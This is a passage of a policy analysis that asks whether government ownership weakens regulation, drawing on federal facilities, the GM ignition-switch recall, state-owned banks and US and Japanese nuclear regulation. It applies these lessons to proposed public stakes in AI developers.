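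### When the federal government polices itself

Konisky and Teodoro's data included only 15 federal power plants, 49 federal hospitals and 73 federal water systems. Regulators face legal as well as political obstacles when they oversee these facilities.

The main obstacle to penalizing federal facilities is sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue or fine the US government unless Congress has clearly consented. Ohio sought penalties for pollution from the Energy Department's uranium-processing plant at Fernald, but in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that neither the Clean Water Act nor the main hazardous-waste law allowed a state to fine a federal agency for past violations. The state could still ask a court to order the agency to comply, and the court could fine the agency if it disobeyed.

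The EPA also belongs to the same executive branch as the agencies it polices. In the 1980s the Justice Department maintained that one executive agency could not sue another, because both answer to the president, who can settle their dispute, and courts hear only disputes between genuine adversaries. The EPA therefore had to negotiate compliance agreements with other agencies, which had less reason to hurry than a private company facing a lawsuit.

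Congress responded to the Ohio ruling within six months by passing the Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992. The act let states fine federal agencies for breaking hazardous-waste law, and let the EPA issue orders to them after giving the agency's head a chance to confer with the EPA's. It still treated agencies differently from private firms. The Energy Department was exempt for three years from fines for storing waste that was both radioactive and hazardous, and stayed exempt after that if it followed an approved plan for treating the waste. The act did not change the Clean Water Act.

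The Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites show why Congress was impatient. The department was responsible for producing weapons there and also set and enforced its own nuclear safety rules, and secrecy kept many outsiders away. In June 1989 the FBI and the EPA raided Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell, the private contractor that ran the plant, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors could pursue the contractor more easily than the government, which owned the plant and set its production goals.

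Congress had already created an outside watchdog in 1988, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Its five members inspect the sites and publish recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. If they find an imminent or severe threat, they also report it to the president. They can embarrass the department, but they cannot overrule it, fine it or close a plant. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the board's access to information, and Congress later strengthened the board's rights. The department made no profit from these sites, so the conflict came from its mission. Civilian nuclear regulation, discussed later, raised the same problem.

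### General Motors under Treasury ownership

General Motors (GM) is a closer parallel to an AI developer. The Treasury took a stake of about 61% in the carmaker during its bankruptcy in July 2009 and sold its last shares in December 2013. Throughout that period, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Transportation Department, regulated the safety of GM's and its competitors' cars. A bailout critic from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, told Congress that taxpayers had spent $80 billion on GM, its finance arm and Chrysler. An expensive recall could have added to a loss that was already politically embarrassing.

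In February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last GM shares, GM began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, shutting down the engine and disabling the air bags. More than 110 people died in accidents linked to the defect.

The timing led to accusations. Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014) reported that Peter Flaherty, president of the National Legal and Policy Center, had asked a House committee to examine whether government ownership influenced the failure to deal with the defect. The Philadelphia Inquirer's opinion article *What the government knew or not* (2014) raised the possibility of a conflict of interest and "willful blindness". When reporters asked Attorney General Eric Holder whether ownership had affected the regulator's response, he said, "I'm not sure that is necessarily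 true," and declined to elaborate.

The most detailed evidence is in the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015). NHTSA had received information about General Motors' ignition switch as early as 2003. In 2007, two employees reviewed a Wisconsin state trooper's report that identified the switch as a possible reason the air bags failed in a fatal crash, but neither recorded the connection. That November, officials declined a proposal to investigate air-bag failures associated with four deaths, partly because they misunderstood how the air bags worked. The employee assigned to monitor the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over.

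All of this happened before the bailout, but the mistakes continued while the Treasury held GM shares. In 2010 two employees read a new crash investigation and neither reported its findings. A colleague who suggested reopening the 2007 proposal dropped the idea because complaints were becoming less frequent. From 2012, GM submitted documents in a file format that NHTSA's software couldn't read, and before the recall, staff reviewed only one of 13 reports that may have concerned the switch.

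If ownership had made NHTSA lenient, we would expect the agency to have handled GM worse after 2009 than before, or worse than it handled other companies. The audit describes similar failures before and after the bailout, and NHTSA was also slow with other manufacturers. One maker of recreational vehicles failed to submit required data on deaths and injuries for almost ten years before the agency acted.

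One figure in the audit looks more suspicious. Between 2013 and the recall, NHTSA's initial screener forwarded 3% of complaints about the affected GM cars for closer review, compared with about 10% of complaints in general. Favouritism could explain this, but so could the screener's habit of giving engine problems low priority, because a slipping switch can look like a stalling engine.

The auditors were assessing NHTSA's procedures, not looking for political influence, and the agency's poor records would have made such influence hard to detect. Of the 32 investigation proposals that NHTSA did not pursue in 2013, 18 had no documented justification. One employee described using his "gut feeling" to judge the office's "appetite" for an issue. An employee who expected his superiors to protect GM could have dropped a case in the same way.

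Other inquiries also found carelessness. In its own reviews, the Transportation Department put most of the blame on GM and identified several failures by NHTSA, according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Facing The Music Over Role In 2014 GM Ignition Recall Crisis* (2015). House Republican staff had an obvious political reason to highlight favouritism by the Obama administration, but they attributed the crisis to the agency's lack of "focus and rigor", according to Steinzor's *(Still) "Unsafe at Any Speed"* (2015).

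The model in the previous section also predicts that regulators will be harsher toward competitors of government-owned firms, as some suspected they were toward Toyota. Toyota recalled about eight million vehicles over unintended acceleration while the Treasury owned GM shares. The Fiscal Times column *Did the Obama White House Protect GM?* (2014) cited a claim by George Person, a former NHTSA official, that the agency had held back findings favourable to Toyota. He said data recorders indicated that drivers in 23 of 40 incidents had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. But Person thought officials feared looking too lenient toward Toyota, which is a different motive from protecting GM.

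Reason's *The General Motors Scandal May Be Worse Than You Think* contrasted the government's treatment of GM with Toyota's $1.2 billion settlement. Toyota agreed to that settlement in March 2014, after the Treasury had sold its GM shares, and admitted misleading customers about two safety problems. The Inquirer article therefore goes too far in calling the issue "bogus", even if driver error caused many of the crashes. GM reached its own $900 million settlement in 2015. A 2011 Inspector General's audit found that NHTSA followed its established procedures in investigating Toyota and other manufacturers. A better test of favouritism would compare how quickly NHTSA investigated similar defects at GM and its rivals before, during and after the Treasury's ownership.

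The government's role as owner had a clearer effect on who would pay for injuries. Under the bankruptcy sale, the new GM accepted responsibility only for accidents on or after 10 July 2009, leaving earlier victims to claim against the remains of the old company. Any buyer might have sought such terms, and the law would have allowed terms that were worse for victims. The Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall* (2014) notes that the new Chrysler at first accepted no liability for its predecessor's cars, and changed its policy after a public outcry.

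### From a waterworks to a minority stake

OpenAI would still differ from a municipal water utility if the government owned 5% of it. Its managers would answer mainly to private investors, its customers could move to Google or Anthropic, and a fine would hurt it financially. The company also would not acquire the government's legal immunity. In 1824, in a case about a bank partly owned by the state of Georgia, the Supreme Court held that a government that becomes a shareholder gives up its sovereign privileges in the company's business. Most of Konisky and Teodoro's reasons for expecting public bodies to break more rules therefore would not apply.

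The reasons to expect regulators to hesitate over government facilities also apply to AI developers. A government that relies on a developer's models for defence would find it hard to suspend them, just as it could not close the Navy, and a developer with allies in Congress might win an exemption, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did. Both problems can exist even if the government owns no shares, but a stake would give more politicians a reason to side with the developer.

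The GM case is somewhat reassuring about the financial interest itself, because the Treasury's initial stake was about twelve times as large as the one OpenAI has discussed, and the inquiries blamed incompetence. But the Treasury always intended to sell, and technical staff in another department made the decisions about GM's defects under a decades-old safety law. For frontier AI, the same White House officials could handle both the shares and the safety decision.

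## Were state-owned banks supervised more leniently and used for politics?

Banks allow a broader test than General Motors did, because economists can compare state-owned and private banks in the same country and year. In many countries the state owns some banks, supervises all of them and pays for the rescue when one fails, while private banks compete for the same customers. *Government Ownership of Banks* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 2002) found that in 1995 the average government owned 42% of its country's ten largest banks, down from 59% in 1970.

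Politicians who control a bank can misuse it, for example by having it lend to farmers before an election. The bank's supervisor can also favour it by letting it break rules that a private bank would have to follow. This leniency, called forbearance, is closer to what critics fear from a government that owns part of an AI developer. Economists have good evidence that politicians misuse state-owned banks. Forbearance is harder to show, because supervisors often keep their dealings with banks secret and a treasury can put new money into a state-owned bank before it visibly fails.

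### Lending before elections

State-owned banks are unusually useful to politicians who want to do favours. Dinç (2005), in *Politicians and banks*, points out that outsiders can rarely tell whether a loan was made for political or commercial reasons, and that a bad loan may show no loss until it falls due. A bank can also lend to almost any business in any region, while politicians can use a state-owned steelworks to do favours only within its own industry.

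Dinç followed the largest banks in 36 countries, up to ten in each, from 1994 to 2000. He counted a bank as state-owned if the state controlled at least 20% of it. State-owned and private banks differ in many ways, so he compared how each group's lending changed in election years. In the 19 emerging markets, state-owned banks increased their lending in election years relative to private banks, by about 11% of a state-owned bank's total loans. For a single bank in the median country, that came to about 0.5% of GDP.

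More than half of this gap came from private banks lending less. Dinç's estimates imply that in election years private banks' loan growth fell by about 3.1% of their assets, while state-owned banks' loan growth rose by about 2.4%. Private banks may become cautious when they don't know who will govern next, although Dinç found no sign that they made up the lost lending the following year. A state-owned bank that kept lending through the uncertainty would look politically motivated in this comparison. The result lost statistical significance in two of his alternative samples, which Dinç attributes to their weaker design, but was stronger in a third.

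Dinç found no election effect in the 17 developed economies. He suggests his test may have missed one because local governments own many of the government-owned banks there and would care more about local elections than national ones.

Cole (2009), in *Fixing Market Failures or Fixing Elections?*, had a cleaner test in India, where states vote in different years. He followed farm credit in 412 districts between 1992 and 1999, a period with 32 state elections. Governments sometimes call elections early, so he used the constitution's five-year schedule to separate the effect of an election from the effect of whatever led a government to call it early. Farm credit from government-owned banks rose by 5 to 10 percentage points in election years, and it rose most where the vote was close. Private banks did not favour close districts, and government-owned banks did so only in election years. Caution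 among private lenders can't explain that pattern. Defaults also increased around elections, and farm output did not measurably rise.

The state politicians who benefited had no formal authority over the banks, but they could steer lending without owning shares. Each state had a committee that coordinated lending to farmers and small firms, often by setting explicit targets, and the ruling state government appointed members to it.

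Political lending can also change what private companies do. Carvalho, in *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks*, used data on individual Brazilian factories and found that manufacturers eligible for government bank loans added jobs in politically attractive regions shortly before competitive elections. The same firms borrowed more from government banks on favourable terms. Job growth later slowed in other regions, so politicians seem to have shifted some jobs between regions instead of creating them. These manufacturers wanted cheap credit, which was enough to give politicians influence over where they hired.

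A government may also turn to its banks because its budget attracts more scrutiny. The Economic Research Forum's *Elections and economic cycles* (2020) found no election cycle in Turkish local government budgets after the ruling AKP came to power in the early 2000s. But lending by state-owned banks followed different cycles in provinces with different political affiliations. Dinç similarly argues that when countries borrow from the International Monetary Fund, limits on government spending may achieve little if politicians can spend through a bank whose accounts lie outside the budget.

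### Cheaper loans and political appointments in Italy

Political influence can reach state-owned banks in a rich country, as it did in Italy. Sapienza (2004), in *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, compared the interest rates that 85 Italian banks charged on credit lines between 1991 and 1995. She matched each company borrowing from a state-owned bank with a similar company borrowing from a private one. Most companies borrowed from both kinds of bank in the same year, so for those she could compare the rates that each kind charged the same company.

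State-owned banks charged about 0.23 percentage points less interest than private banks on average. After Sapienza adjusted for differences such as the size and riskiness of the banks, the gap was 0.44 points, or €4,400 a year on a loan of €1 million. This subsidy only partly fits a benevolent aim, such as providing cheap credit to poor regions or to companies that private banks turn away. Companies in the poorer south did get the largest discounts. But companies with plenty of unused credit at private banks also got discounts, and large firms got bigger ones than small firms, even though small firms generally find it harder to borrow.

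To test for political influence more directly, Sapienza identified the chairperson's party at 36 state-owned banks. The banks charged lower interest rates in provinces where that party was stronger, but the effect was small. For the largest party, whose vote ranged from 7% in Bolzano to 52% in Avellino, it was 0.09 percentage points. Party strength accounts for only a small part of the discount, and the rest could reflect regional policy, poor management or patronage that election results don't capture.

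Political parties could influence the banks because they chose who ran them. Until 1993, a committee that reflected the parties' strength in parliament appointed the banks' directors and managers. On one day in October 1992, it appointed 72 chairpersons, vice-chairpersons and chief executives. Britain tried to avoid this kind of control over the banks it rescued in 2008 by giving its shares to a separate company, UK Financial Investments.

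### Sparing banks that have failed

A supervisor who finds that a bank is insolvent can close it, sell it or ask the government to take it over. Any of these can hurt a government before an election, since depositors may panic, borrowers may lose their credit and taxpayers may have to cover the losses. Waiting usually makes the losses bigger, because a bank with no capital left to lose can take big risks with its depositors' money.

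*The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) studied large banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. In *Too Many to Fail?* (2011), Brown and Dinç found that governments were also less likely to act when the rest of the banking system was weak, especially when the government had a large budget deficit.

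The banks in the 2005 study were private, so the study cannot show what ownership adds. It does show that governments, as supervisors and rescuers, can be lenient for political reasons toward banks they do not own. The link between delays and budget deficits suggests that governments also delay for financial reasons, since a government short of cash has reason to put off a rescue it will have to pay for.

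The same government might be even slower to act against a bank it owns, because admitting that the bank is insolvent would mean writing off the public's shares as well as paying for the repair, and ministers could not blame private owners. But closing a state-owned bank may also matter less to depositors, who expect the government to stand behind it. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare how soon and how severely the supervisor acted against state-owned and private banks with the same shortage of capital. The lending studies described above measure what banks did with their money, not whether supervisors objected.

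The higher share of unpaid loans at state-owned banks is only weak evidence that supervisors were lenient with them. Panizza (2024), in *Bank ownership around the world*, assembled data on more than 6,500 banks in 181 countries and found that borrowers had stopped repaying 9.4% of loans at the average state-owned bank, compared with 6.5% at the average bank of any kind. A strict supervisor might have prevented some of those loans. But state-owned banks may also lend to riskier customers on purpose, and some became state-owned only because they had failed under private owners.

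### India's central bank and the banks it could not close

India is a more direct case of a supervisor overseeing its own government's banks. The government nationalised the 14 largest private banks in 1969 and more in 1980, and replaced their boards with its own appointees. The central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), supervises both state-owned and private banks. It also sat on the state committees that, as Cole describes, set targets for farm lending, so it helped coordinate some of the lending whose safety it was supposed to judge.

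The law gave the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) less power over state-owned banks than over private ones. Urjit Patel, then its governor, explained the difference in a March 2018 speech, *Banking Regulatory Powers Should Be Ownership Neutral*, weeks after the state-owned Punjab National Bank disclosed a fraud of roughly $2 billion. At a private bank, the RBI could remove directors and managers, replace the board, force a merger or revoke the licence. It could do none of this at a nationalised bank, which did not need an RBI licence. Patel asked for the same powers over both kinds of bank. The finance ministry thought the RBI already had enough power, including through its nominees on the state-owned banks' boards.

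The RBI could still inspect and fine state-owned banks, and in 2015 it began a review that made Indian banks report bad loans they had been disguising. State-owned banks held most of these loans, and their reported bad loans rose to nearly 15% of their lending by March 2018. The RBI would hardly have started this review if it had been determined to protect the government's banks. By mid-2018 it had also placed 11 of the 21 state-owned banks under a regime that restricts weak banks' lending and expansion until they recover.

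The government then pressed the RBI to loosen those restrictions, arguing that they left small businesses short of credit. Patel resigned that December, citing personal reasons. In January and February 2019, under his successor, the RBI released five state-owned banks from the regime, and a general election followed in April and May. This sequence seems to fit what critics of public ownership would predict, but the government had also put new capital into the banks, which helped them meet the RBI's conditions for release. The government would also have had a political reason to complain about credit to small businesses even if private investors had owned the banks.

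India has since repaired the state-owned banks' finances more than it has changed the law. Mergers reduced the number of these banks to 12 in 2020, the last one under the restrictive regime left it in 2022, and bad loans fell below 3% of lending by 2025. Parliament strengthened the RBI's powers over co-operative banks in 2020. The changes in a 2025 banking law included letting state-owned banks set their auditors' pay, but neither law gave the RBI the powers over state-owned banks that Patel had requested. The recovery suggests that a supervisor with limited powers can achieve a lot when the government is willing to pay to repair the banks, but it does not show what the RBI could do if the government refused.

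### Did state ownership harm the wider economy?

Evidence of political lending does not settle whether countries would be better off without state-owned banks. La Porta and colleagues thought countries probably would be better off without them. Across 92 countries, they found that financial markets later developed more slowly, and income and productivity grew less, where governments owned more of the banking system in 1970. They took this as support for the "political" theory that governments acquire banks to reward supporters. The rival "development" theory is that governments acquire banks to finance worthwhile projects that private banks neglect.

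Panizza (2021), in *State-Owned Commercial Banks*, objects that comparing countries can't separate the effect of state ownership from that of other lasting differences between them. Countries with weak courts, for instance, might have both slow growth and more state-owned banks. Using data that follow the same countries over time, he found no robust link between state ownership and later growth or financial development. He also found that banking crises predicted increases in state ownership but high state ownership did not predict crises, as one would expect if governments often become bank owners by rescuing failing banks.

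His newer dataset, from 1995 to 2020, likewise shows no robust link with growth. This weakens the claim that state-owned banks hold back economies, but it does not contradict the evidence about elections. A few percentage points of farm credit could go to marginal districts every five years without noticeably affecting a country's growth rate.

State-owned banks can also help steady the economy. Private banks usually lend freely in booms and cut back in recessions, which makes both more extreme. Panizza found that in emerging and developing economies, lending by state-owned banks follows the business cycle less closely. In the 2024 study, their steadying effect was larger after positive economic shocks than after negative ones, so they may do more to restrain booms than to soften recessions.

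Brazil, where Carvalho found political lending, has also used its government banks for a defensible public purpose. Joaquim, Netto and Ornelas (2025) studied an unexpected expansion of government bank lending meant to counter the market power of private banks. Private banks cut their rates in response, especially for smaller firms, and employment grew at a relatively low cost per job. But firms that relied on government banks took on much more debt, and more of them defaulted. A study of Brazil's privatisation of banks owned by its state governments, which its author summarised for the World Bank, also supports the development theory more than the political one.

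A minister who can tell a state-owned bank to keep lending in a recession can also tell it to lend more before an election, and borrowers may be grateful in either case.

### From banks to AI developers

Politicians could use an AI developer as they have used banks only if it had something to hand out. It could place data centres and jobs in contested districts, or offer cheap services to favoured customers. But few companies can reach as many voters with as little scrutiny as a bank making millions of small loans, so an AI developer is probably less useful for buying votes. It may be more useful in other ways, such as shaping what people read.

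How well these findings apply to AI firms depends partly on the size of the government's stake. The banks in Dinç's study were at least 20% state-controlled, and Italian parties could appoint their banks' leaders. OpenAI's proposed 5% stake would fall well below that threshold, while the 50% stake proposed by Senator Sanders would be much closer to the banks in these studies. However, the Indian committees show that politicians can influence a company without formal control, as the White House already can through export licences.

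Brown and Dinç's results suggest that officials put off closing failing private banks until after elections. Officials might also delay restricting a popular AI model until after an election, whoever owns the developer. A public stake would give them another reason to wait, because the restriction would cause the government a visible loss. The banking evidence does not measure how much longer they would wait for that reason.

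The RBI's weakness came from Indian statutes that treated nationalised banks differently. A minority stake in OpenAI would not by itself take away any regulator's powers, but Congress might have to pass a law to create a public fund, and companies giving up shares would have a strong reason to ask for concessions in the same bill. Legislators could check the bill for such concessions and write in Patel's principle that a regulator should have the same powers over a company in the fund as over its competitors outside it.

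## What happened when the same body promoted and policed nuclear power?

Private companies built most of the nuclear power plants in the United States and Japan. The two governments owned little of the industry but badly wanted it to grow. Their history helps separate a government's desire for an industry to succeed from its desire to profit from its own investment, two motives that tend to occur together when states own banks. In both countries, promotion weakened safety regulation, and government shareholdings played no part. Japan's government then took over the company that ran the wrecked Fukushima plant, so the country's new nuclear regulator had to police a state-owned operator.

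### The Atomic Energy Commission's double mandate

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology to private companies. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that already made nuclear weapons, to both encourage a civilian industry and protect the public from its hazards. The AEC paid for research and lent companies government-owned fuel without charge for seven years, but it did not own the commercial plants. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) lists ten roles the AEC played toward the industry, including subsidizer, publicist, inspector and enforcer.

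In one early case, the AEC put promoting nuclear power ahead of regulating it. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it burns, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that nobody knew enough to be sure the reactor would be safe there. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

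The commissioners granted a conditional permit that August by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily do so before they were satisfied about safety, but said waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor. Congress responded in 1957 by making the expert panel's reports public and requiring a hearing on every reactor. Congressional staff also considered a separate safety agency, but advised against one because qualified people were scarce. Part of the Detroit reactor's core melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

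Promoting nuclear power did not make the AEC's commissioners careful, even though they knew that a bad accident could destroy the industry. According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), companies were hesitant to invest, and AEC officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build the reactors. A failure to get reactors built would be obvious right away, while an accident was a remote possibility.

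### What came out about emergency cooling

By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors several times larger than most in operation. If a pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, radioactive decay would keep heating the fuel even after the chain reaction stopped. In a large reactor the melted core might break through the building meant to contain it. Public safety therefore depended on an emergency system that could flood the core with water within a minute or so.

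The AEC had hardly tested emergency cooling systems. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at its Idaho test station heated a model core nine inches long, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real systems would fail, but the AEC's computer programs for judging those systems had not predicted the result.

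According to Walker and Wellock, who were historians at the agency that now regulates US reactors, the AEC withheld information about the tests even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The AEC was under pressure to license plants faster, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to back the breeder programme. In June 1971 it issued interim safety criteria. Every reactor then operating or awaiting a licence could meet them, although some might have had to run at lower power.

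The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the criteria and joined other campaigners in national hearings that began in January 1972. The AEC released internal memos under threat of a lawsuit. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a sympathetic account of the campaign from the early 1970s, quotes one by Morris Rosen, the official in charge of assessing reactor systems, and his deputy. They rejected the whole approach weeks before the AEC adopted it, writing that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough "to provide a clear basis for licensing". The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post as the hearings opened.

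The AEC had cancelled experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory soon after fuel rods in them swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted peak. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the AEC's contractor in Idaho, testified that his laboratory had to cut nearly all discussion of what its failed tests meant for real reactors. Milton Shaw, whose reactor development division at the AEC controlled the research, accepted the word "censoring" but defended the practice as keeping speculation out of factual reports.

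Shaw's division was responsible for developing new reactors, and it also controlled research into whether existing ones were safe. The journalist Robert Gillette reported in *Science* that from 1965 to 1968 the AEC diverted or failed to spend $12 million, or 8.5%, of the money Congress had provided for reactor safety research. Shaw's job of developing reactors gave him about as strong a reason to neglect that research as owning shares in a power company would have.

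Walker and Wellock say that the regulatory staff took the Idaho results seriously and expected to solve the problem soon. After 135 days of hearings, the AEC issued a final rule in December 1973 that lowered the permitted peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and made other modest changes.

Even a regulator with no promotional duties could worry about the industry's survival. In September 1972 Stephen Hanauer, an AEC safety expert, proposed that the agency stop approving reactors with pressure-suppression containment, in which water or ice condenses escaping steam so that the building around the reactor can be smaller. Joseph Hendrie, a senior member of the regulatory staff, found the idea attractive in some ways but replied that reversing an accepted policy at that time "could well be the end of nuclear power", partly because it would cast doubt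 on plants that already had licences (Hendrie 1972). The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out after the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident that the reactors there had this kind of containment, though a different design might not have survived the long loss of power either.

The AEC could still tighten a rule against the industry's wishes when critics had public attention and compliance was fairly cheap, as it did with radiation limits. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, estimated that if every American received the dose the AEC allowed for large populations, 17,000 more people would develop cancer each year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. The AEC and most radiation experts rejected the estimate, partly because plants could not expose the whole country to that dose. The AEC still proposed design targets in June 1971 that cut permitted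 releases roughly a hundredfold. Companies protested, though most plants already released less than 3% of the old limits.

### Was it the split or the accident?

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and two new agencies opened in January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety and licensing. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, promotion and the weapons programme, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

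Critics had long complained of the AEC's conflict of interest, but Congress had reasons besides safety for splitting it. Nixon had asked for the split during the energy crisis that followed the Arab oil embargo, hoping a separate agency would license plants faster.

Campaigners, judges and a new chairman brought about much of the tightening while the AEC still both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1971 a federal court forced it to take environmental reviews seriously. Its next chairman, James Schlesinger, then told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political battles. By 1974 the AEC had proposed cutting radiation releases and revised its cooling rule.

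The biggest changes after the split followed the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments, and about half of a reactor's core melted. The NRC had been independent of the promoters for four years, but a presidential commission still found traces of the old promotional outlook in its practices, and said its organisation and attitudes left it unable to ensure safety. The NRC stopped granting operating licences until February 1980, toughened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at every site and required plans for evacuating people within ten miles.

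This sequence suggests that public pressure and the accident did more than the split to produce new rules, but it does not rule out that the split had some effect. Walker and Wellock argue that the NRC's safety judgements were harder to override because its commissioners had no duty to develop reactors. If the AEC had still existed in 1979, it might have made the same changes, or it might have tried to settle the matter quietly, as it did in 1971.

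### Japan put its regulator inside the promoting ministry

Unlike the United States, Japan placed its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Officials moved between promoting and regulating nuclear power, and some later joined power companies. Toru Ishida, who headed the ministry's energy agency until 2010, became an adviser to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) in January 2011.

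In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power needed to cool TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi reactors, and three of them melted down. In July 2012 an independent inquiry set up by Japan's parliament blamed "collusion" between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and said that, contrary to TEPCO's claim, the accident could have been foreseen and prevented (Banks, *The Fukushima accident*). Regulators and managers had "deliberately postponed" safety decisions despite several chances to act, according to the inquiry's report as quoted in Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012).

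Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the inquiry described the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator, NISA, as regulatory capture. In the inquiry's account, TEPCO knew more about its plants than NISA did, and it used the industry's lobby group to resist or delay new rules that might interrupt operations or help people suing it. Both had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, but did not specifically instruct it to take any.

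A company's capture of its regulator and a ministry's promotion of nuclear power are different problems, but here they reinforced each other. NISA officials who wanted to resist TEPCO would have needed support from a ministry that wanted the reactors to run. The inquiry was one of four major investigations, and *Lessons From Fukushima* notes that the sponsors of each suspected the others of bias. But the basic facts about NISA's place in the ministry were not in dispute.

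The Japanese government owned almost no shares in TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant. In 2011 TEPCO was a listed company owned mainly by banks, insurers and private investors, and its only notable public shareholder was Tokyo's metropolitan government, with less than 3%. The failure at Fukushima is therefore evidence about promotion and regulatory capture. People who cite it as an argument against public stakes also need to show how owning shares would have made the conflict of interest worse.

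In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five members with parliament's consent. Its founding law was meant to stop staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The new authority issued stricter standards in 2013 and made every plant apply again. By early 2026, 15 reactors had restarted, compared with 54 in service before the accident.

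The separation has since loosened. In 2023 parliament moved the rule limiting reactors' operating lives from the NRA's law to one that METI administers, which allowed some reactors to run beyond 60 years. The NRA's commissioners had approved the change by four votes to one, an unusual split. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific or technical finding justified it. Officials from the NRA's secretariat had discussed the change privately with METI before the commissioners formally took it up.

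### Regulating TEPCO under state ownership

TEPCO could not pay for the disaster alone. In July 2012 a government-backed fund, which METI helps oversee, put ¥1 trillion into the company and took just over half the votes. The government later planned to recover about ¥4 trillion of decontamination costs by selling those shares at a profit. For the shares to gain that much, TEPCO needed higher earnings, and the obvious source was its idle Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. TEPCO expected each reactor it restarted there to improve its annual profit by roughly ¥100 billion.

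The NRA thus had to judge a plant whose closure cost the NRA's own government money. Critics predict the same conflict when governments own stakes in AI developers. The NRA's record on four applications gives a rough comparison.

| Plant | Operator | Time from application to decision | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 | Kyushu Electric, private | 14 months | Approved, 2014 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7 | TEPCO, state-controlled | 51 months | Approved, 2017 |
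| Onagawa 2 | Tohoku Electric, private | 74 months | Approved, 2020 |
| Tsuruga 2 | Japan Atomic Power, owned mainly by utilities | 108 months | Refused, 2024 |

TEPCO waited much longer than Kyushu Electric to pass review, but Kyushu Electric's Sendai plant uses pressurised-water reactors, while TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, like Onagawa, uses boiling-water reactors similar to those at Fukushima. TEPCO's two reactors were the first boiling-water reactors to pass, because the NRA had decided in 2015 to concentrate on them. That decision could reflect favouritism, or it could equally reflect how far the technical work had progressed, since questions about earthquakes held up other plants.

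The NRA also examined whether TEPCO was fit to run a nuclear plant, a test it did not apply to other companies in the same way. It made TEPCO write safety promises into its legally binding operating rules.

The NRA later treated the plant more harshly. An employee had used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room in 2020, and TEPCO had left intruder detectors broken. In April 2021 the NRA barred the company from moving nuclear fuel there, which made a restart impossible. It lifted the ban only in December 2023, although the prime minister had publicly called in August 2022 for the plant to restart. The local governor took another two years to consent. Unit 6 restarted in January 2026, stopped within hours because of an alarm in the control-rod system, and started again in February.

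The state's majority stake in TEPCO evidently did not stop the NRA from imposing an expensive ban on the company. The NRA also refused to approve the Tsuruga reactor, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath it, even though TEPCO owned more than a quarter of the plant's operator. These decisions do not show that ownership had no effect, because TEPCO had caused the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl and any new regulator would have wanted to look strict with it. Isolating the effect of ownership would require comparing the NRA's treatment of TEPCO with its treatment of a privately owned company with the same history, and no such company exists.

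### Promoting an industry is different from owning it

The earlier model of a regulator's decision can include promotion. Suppose that officials give an extra weight p to any loss that slows an industry they want to grow. A regulator under pressure from both promotion and ownership then delays a product only if

B > L(1 + p + wa).

As before, B is the expected harm avoided, L is the owners' loss, a is the state's share of the company and w is the extra weight on public money. The AEC had no shares in commercial reactors, so a was zero and only p mattered. If p were 0.5, the expected harm avoided would have to be 50% higher before the regulator acted, the same increase that a 5% stake produces when w is 10.

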